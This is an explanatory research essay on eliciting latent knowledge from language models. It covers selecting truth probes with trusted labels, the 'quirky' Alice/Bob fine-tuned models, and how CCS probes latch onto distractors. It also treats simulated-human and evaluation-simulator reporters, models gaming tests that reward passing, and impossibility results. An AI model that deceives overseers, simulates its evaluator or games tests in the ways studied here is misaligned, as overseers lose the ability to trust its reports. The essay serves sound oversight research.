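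A second test tracks the activations during the search. Epoch has published transcripts of some attempts, so a researcher can run an open model on one and record the probe's verdict after each paragraph. If the verdict becomes correct well before the text states it, the activations contain information that is not yet in the text. But the probe may be responding to the direction of the argument, since a long attempt to build a counterexample suggests that the conjecture is false. The researcher can check this by running the same test on failed attempts at the same problems. If the probe becomes just as confident in the wrong verdict when the argument favors it, the probe is only detecting the direction of the argument.

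Factoring is an easy way to test the probe before using it on open problems. The researcher picks numbers long enough that the model needs written reasoning, generates a thousand questions, and applies the probe after the question and again after each reasoning step. The probe's accuracy should start near 50% and rise sharply once the factor appears. If the probe still misses the verdict at that point, its failure on an open problem would not be evidence that the model lacks the answer.

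## Using the questions to choose a probe, and what the choice shows

Once the deciding questions and their labels are ready, the researcher uses them to compare candidates whose weights are already fixed.

### The procedure

1. The researcher searches for candidates without the trusted labels. The search can use unlabeled statements, as CCS does, or easy statements that anyone can label.
2. Easy questions show which end of each signal means "true". The facts and people's opinions agree on them, so this step favors neither and uses up no trusted labels. Any candidate that scores near 50% on easy questions drops out.
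3. The researcher freezes each candidate, which means fixing its weights, its layer, its cutoff and the wording of the statements, and writes down what score the winner must reach.
4. All the candidates answer every deciding question of the first kind.
5. The leader, and any candidate too close to it to rule out, then answer a second kind of question, on a different subject and with labels from a different source.

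Suppose a search has produced four candidates (all scores in this example are invented). The first kind of question asks whether a newly published experiment found an increase or a decrease, and the second asks whether a man wrote the first of two blog posts. On both kinds, the model's own accuracy is 80% and people's is 60%. Correcting for guessing lowers these scores to 60% and 20%, so the knowledge gap is 0.4. With four candidates, 286 labels are enough to limit the chance of a wrong choice to 1%, and the researcher collects 300 of each kind.

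| | Easy questions | Experiments | Blog authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 97% | 61% | 59% |
| Candidate B | 94% | 79% | 77% |
| Candidate C | 91% | 80% | 51% |
| Candidate D | 95% | 52% | 50% |
| People | 98% | 60% | 60% |
| The model's own answers | 96% | 80% | 80% |

If the researcher had used only easy questions, they would have picked A, which is probably the simulated human. To check, they can compare A's answers with people's answers one question at a time. If the two were independent, they would agree on about 52% of the experiments, so agreement on 85% would suggest that A tracks people's opinions.

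C leads B by only three questions out of 300 on the experiments, which could easily be luck, so both probes go on to the second kind of question. B leads by 78 questions there. C might represent which results scientists tend to publish, which would not help with blog posts. B's accuracy of 77% has a 95% range of about 72% to 82%, so it is clearly above people's accuracy and consistent with the model's. If B had scored 70% on both kinds, the researcher would have to suspect a mixture that follows the facts on some topics and human opinion on others.

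### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In the experiment closest to this procedure, from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained each model to give two conflicting sets of answers. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve sets of yes/no questions, which produced 96 models. Each one learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition set, a sum counts as correct for Bob if its first digit is one too high, so the model should call "35 + 21 = 66" true for Bob and false for Alice. In the set about capitals, the answer for Bob is the largest city in the region.

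The researchers then fitted linear probes on prompts containing Alice's name. In those prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the training data cannot determine which of the two a probe will track. In prompts with Bob's name, the two answers differ.

Mallen and colleagues used harder questions as a stand-in for questions that people cannot check. They ranked the questions in each set by difficulty, for example by the size of the smaller number in a sum or the population of a city. They fitted the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Questions that defeat experts would have been closer to the real problem, but the researchers would have had no labels for scoring the probes.

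They measured how much of the difference between Bob's answers and the correct ones a probe recovered:

share of the gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, which averaged 0.53. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, which averaged 0.87. The best method, an ordinary supervised probe trained on contrast pairs, reached 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, recovering 75% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

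The results behind these averages varied widely between sets. On hard questions, the best method recovered 92% of the gap for judging the mood of reviews but only 40% for science exam questions. Two of the sets gave no usable figure because the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so the floor was almost as high as the ceiling.

CCS recovered 54% when the researchers fitted it on Alice's easy questions and 15% when they fitted it on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. Adding the hard questions made CCS worse, even though the main attraction of a method without labels is that it can use them directly. A search should therefore include candidates fitted on easy statements alone.

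CCS was also sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap with a single template and nothing with a mixture of ten or more, while the best labeled method fell only from 87% to 83%. When the researchers ended every text by asking whether the statement was factually correct, CCS recovered 52%. These results are a reason to keep the format the same even when the subjects vary.

Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to write. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the earliest layer whose AUROC, minus 0.5, is at least 95% of the best layer's. If the best layer scores 0.90, this means choosing the first layer that reaches 0.88. Alternatively, one can use the deciding questions to choose the layer, but this requires more labels because there are more candidates to compare.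 Seven methods on 32 layers make 224 candidates, which need 501 labels at a knowledge gap of 0.4, as in the invented example. Four candidates need 286.

The result is encouraging, but the conditions were favorable. Fine-tuning rewarded correct answers whenever Alice's name appeared, which may have helped keep those answers easy to read from the activations. Bob's mistakes follow crude rules and occur when his name appears in the prompt. A simulated expert would be right far more often than Bob, and the model could simulate one without the prompt mentioning an expert.

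Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the full experiment. *MechELK* (2026) lists the quirky models among its tests, but describes them as one set of 1,200 factual questions and uses partly different base models. In a related experiment, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to hint at a secret word without stating it (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internals. They knew the word, so they had a trusted label, but finding one hidden word is a different task from judging whether statements are true.

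### When something other than truth stands out

Labels can pick out a probe that tracks the truth only if the search has found one, and experiments in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* suggest that it often won't. For any way of sorting the questions into true and false, there is a probe that produces that sorting with zero CCS loss. The proof assigns each question a 1 or a 0 to match the sorting, then sets p⁺ to that number and p⁻ to one minus it, which makes both penalties zero. A second theorem extends this to probes that are less than certain. Replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with one minus their values on any chosen questions flips the verdicts on those questions. The loss stays the same if it treats high and low probabilities alike, which the original version did not quite do.

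The loss therefore gives no reason to expect the probe to find truth, and which feature it finds depends on which is most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS classified the reviews well without the extra words, but with them its accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the probes sorted the texts perfectly by which word they ended in.

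In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion on the review from a character named Alice. The probes then predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only detect whether the word for her opinion matches the word at the end of the text, rather than represent the opinion itself.

A third experiment is more troubling for anyone building a question set. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice sorted texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then matched Alice's wrong answers on new texts about companies but did well on every other topic. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. Such a probe would still score well on a set of deciding questions that left out companies.

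Labeled probes worked well in all these experiments, so the correct answers could be read from the activations. When different starting weights lead to different features, a researcher can run the search many times and use the labels to choose among the results. If half the runs find the truth, at least one of ten runs will almost certainly find it, but more runs don't help if every run finds Alice's opinion.

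Canavan and colleagues tested a less artificial distraction. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, with a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods without labels, and of those trained on an easier task, fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. They suggest the character's agreement is more prominent to the model than the other two cues.

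Another test used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, nearly all the methods matched the political labels better than the correctness labels. The exceptions combined many directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. Mixing the CCS loss with labels from an easier task helped in some tests but was not reliable.

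A test with trusted labels would detect a candidate that follows political leaning everywhere, because the candidate would score about 50% on statements whose leaning is unrelated to their truth. If the test contained no political statements, it wouldn't detect a candidate that follows leaning only on those. The researcher can also add a misleading cue, such as a note that an expert disagrees with the statement, to a randomly chosen half of the deciding questions. A candidate that tracks the facts should give about the same answers with and without the note.

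### A candidate that tracks the check

Suppose training has rewarded a model whenever a program it wrote passed a set of tests. It would then be useful for the model to represent whether a program will pass. If a researcher labels statements such as "this function sorts any list correctly" by running those tests, that feature and correctness both match every label. The gap between them is zero, so no number of labels can distinguish them.

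If a function passes tests on lists of up to a thousand items but fails on lists of a million, the label that calls it correct is wrong. The candidate probe that tracks correctness is then marked wrong for disagreeing with the label, while the one that tracks passing is marked right. The two can also differ on questions that no test covers, such as whether the program contains a hidden weakness that only its author can trigger.

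Researchers can separate them by collecting cases in which a better check has overturned the first one, such as functions that pass the short tests but fail a longer set. If a candidate labels seven of these functions as incorrect, it isn't tracking the short tests, although it might be tracking the longer ones. Christiano and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the simulated human, who can always become a little better informed.

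Using several unrelated kinds of check narrows down what the chosen probe could be tracking. A rival probe could match labels from programs, later events and laboratory measurements only by tracking a general feature such as "somebody will confirm this". A model trained only to predict text has less obvious reason to form that feature than one trained on automatic rewards, so it is worth knowing how the developers trained a model before trusting a choice based on one kind of check.

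### An impossibility result

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this problem. They represent the world as a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. The developers can see some of the variables but not others. An AI system answers questions about the variables, and an evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. An honest answer is the one the system itself considers most probable.

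The proof makes several assumptions:

- The system and the developers think about the world in terms of the same variables, so nothing is lost in translation.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in at least one situation outside it.
- The training method is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in every training situation.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer the evaluator would believe. Like the simulated human, it gets the same reward as an honest system whenever the evaluator is right, so a method with nothing else to distinguish the simulator from the honest system can return either.

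Friedl and colleagues use the example of a system that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. All the labels may be correct, but some code contains bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The training data cannot determine whether the system will report such a bug or say what the engineer would think.

The theorem shows that a dishonest outcome is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is. A second, stronger theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn to predict them, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator, because honest answers would earn less reward. Mistakes do less harm when choosing from a fixed list of probes. A few wrong labels lower the truthful probe's score by a few points, which matters mainly when the gap between probes is small.

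Labels on hidden facts change which simulator is possible. Before 1846, astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that another planet existed, but nobody had identified Neptune through a telescope. When Johann Galle did so, he could check what others had only inferred. A deciding question similarly gives the researcher a check that the simulated human lacks. The simulated human then answers incorrectly on the test, so the researcher can rule it out.

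But the check now takes the evaluator's place in the theorem. If the check is right on every test question but would be wrong in some other situation, a candidate that tracks the check can still match every label. Only a check that is right in all situations would avoid the theorem's conclusion, and a researcher with one wouldn't need a probe.

Indifference is the other assumption that could be challenged. The result covers training methods that depend only on a system's behavior, but a search for probes also uses the system's internals. The search might favor the truth because the truth is easier to read or appears in an earlier layer. Friedl and colleagues suggest using methods that draw on internals to improve feedback. The final comparison can't favor the truth in this way, because it uses only the candidates' answers. If two candidates tie on every deciding question, the researcher needs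 some other reason to prefer one.

### If truth is represented simply

Burns expects truth to be one of a few features that a model represents simply, in which case it should be easy to separate from the others. This depends on whether the truth is simpler to decode than the answer that training rewards, as the commenter asked. If it is, most reasonable ways of fitting a probe should find the truth.

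The pessimistic examples usually assume the opposite. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for ways to train an honest reporter and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes one group of proposals that rewarded reporters whose answers vary with what happens in the vault, even when the video looks the same. A reporter that simulates a human can pass that test by using the model's activations as random numbers to pick a story that fits the video. Other proposals looked for signs that a reporter was predicting human behavior, but scrambling the simulation could hide those signs. Both counterexamples assume that imitating people is much simpler and faster than translating what the model knows.

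Checkable questions that people cannot answer would expose both a reporter that picks a random story and a scrambled simulated human. The first would score about 50% on them, and the second would still make human mistakes. Simplicity matters most outside the test, where no labels are available.

The evidence on simplicity is mixed. Mallen and colleagues found that probes recovered more of the gap on more capable base models. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe only to judge which of two numbers was larger, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. Its AUROC was 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B and 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model's result is hard to explain unless the model represents correct answers to the two tasks in similar ways. But the same type of probe tracked political leaning on the PolitiFact statements, at least on the smaller model.

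Farquhar and colleagues also dispute that there will be few rivals. They argue that a model predicts internet text better if it represents the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitious people and many famous individuals.

A preference for simple rules can even correct faulty labels. Neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first, so a model with a clear concept of truth may learn to apply it despite scattered errors in the labels. Harris, Corra and colleagues point out in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) that this is less likely to work when the errors follow a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user. They propose describing the evaluator in each training prompt, then describing a stricter one when using the model.

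They tried this on one-digit sums with rewards that favored agreement. The model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers after ordinary training and 21.6% with the descriptions, but in three of the nine training runs it kept its original tendency to agree. A researcher could also test probes this way, by showing the same statement with descriptions of different evaluators and distrusting any candidate probe whose verdict changes with the description.

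Burns's hope also requires the direction that works on checkable statements to work on uncheckable ones. A researcher can test part of this by leaving out one kind of checkable question at a time, using the rest to choose a probe, and scoring it on the kind left out. If the probes succeeded on all ten of ten kinds, the failure rate across kinds could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that bound below 10% would take 29 successes with no failures. Both figures assume that uncheckable questions resemble a random sample of the checkable kinds. They probably don't, since whatever makes them hard to check may also change how the model represents them.

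### Signs that the choice has failed

Some failures are visible to a careful user:

| What the user sees | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Every candidate scores about 50% on deciding questions, but a labeled probe does well on held-out ones | The search missed the truth |
| The winner beats people but falls well short of the model | It follows the facts on some topics and opinion on others |
| Its mistakes are the same as people's | It is a simulated human with more information than the people tested |
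| Its verdicts change when the prompt mentions someone's opinion | It tracks a more prominent feature |
| A different candidate wins on each kind of question | No candidate tracks truth across subjects |

For questions without labels, Mallen and colleagues tested an anomaly detector. They recorded the pattern of probe scores across all the layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new question departed from that pattern. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. The detector needs no examples of failure, but it only detects that the model is processing a question unusually, so it can flag questions the probe gets right and miss ones it gets wrong.

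A sudden change in a reporter's answers at the point where humans can no longer check them could be another sign that it is simulating a human. One contest entry describes a series of robberies in which a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames and the video shows nothing unusual. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulated human suddenly reports that the diamond is safe. A researcher could write a similar series of questions that gradually become harder to check and look for a jump in the answers. The Alignment Research Center objects that a small change in activations can represent a large change in the world, so penalizing jumps would not guarantee an honest reporter. A jump is therefore a reason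 to investigate, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the reporter is honest.

A candidate probe that passes every check but is wrong on questions the checks don't cover would produce none of the signs in the table. Canavan and colleagues warn of this kind of silent failure when people use these methods to look for harm they couldn't notice themselves. The researcher can at least record the probe's outputs on questions that nobody can check yet, and score them when a new instrument, a leaked document or a proof supplies the answer. Those scores would test the probe on questions that couldn't be checked when the researcher chose it, but the results might not carry over to questions that never become checkable.
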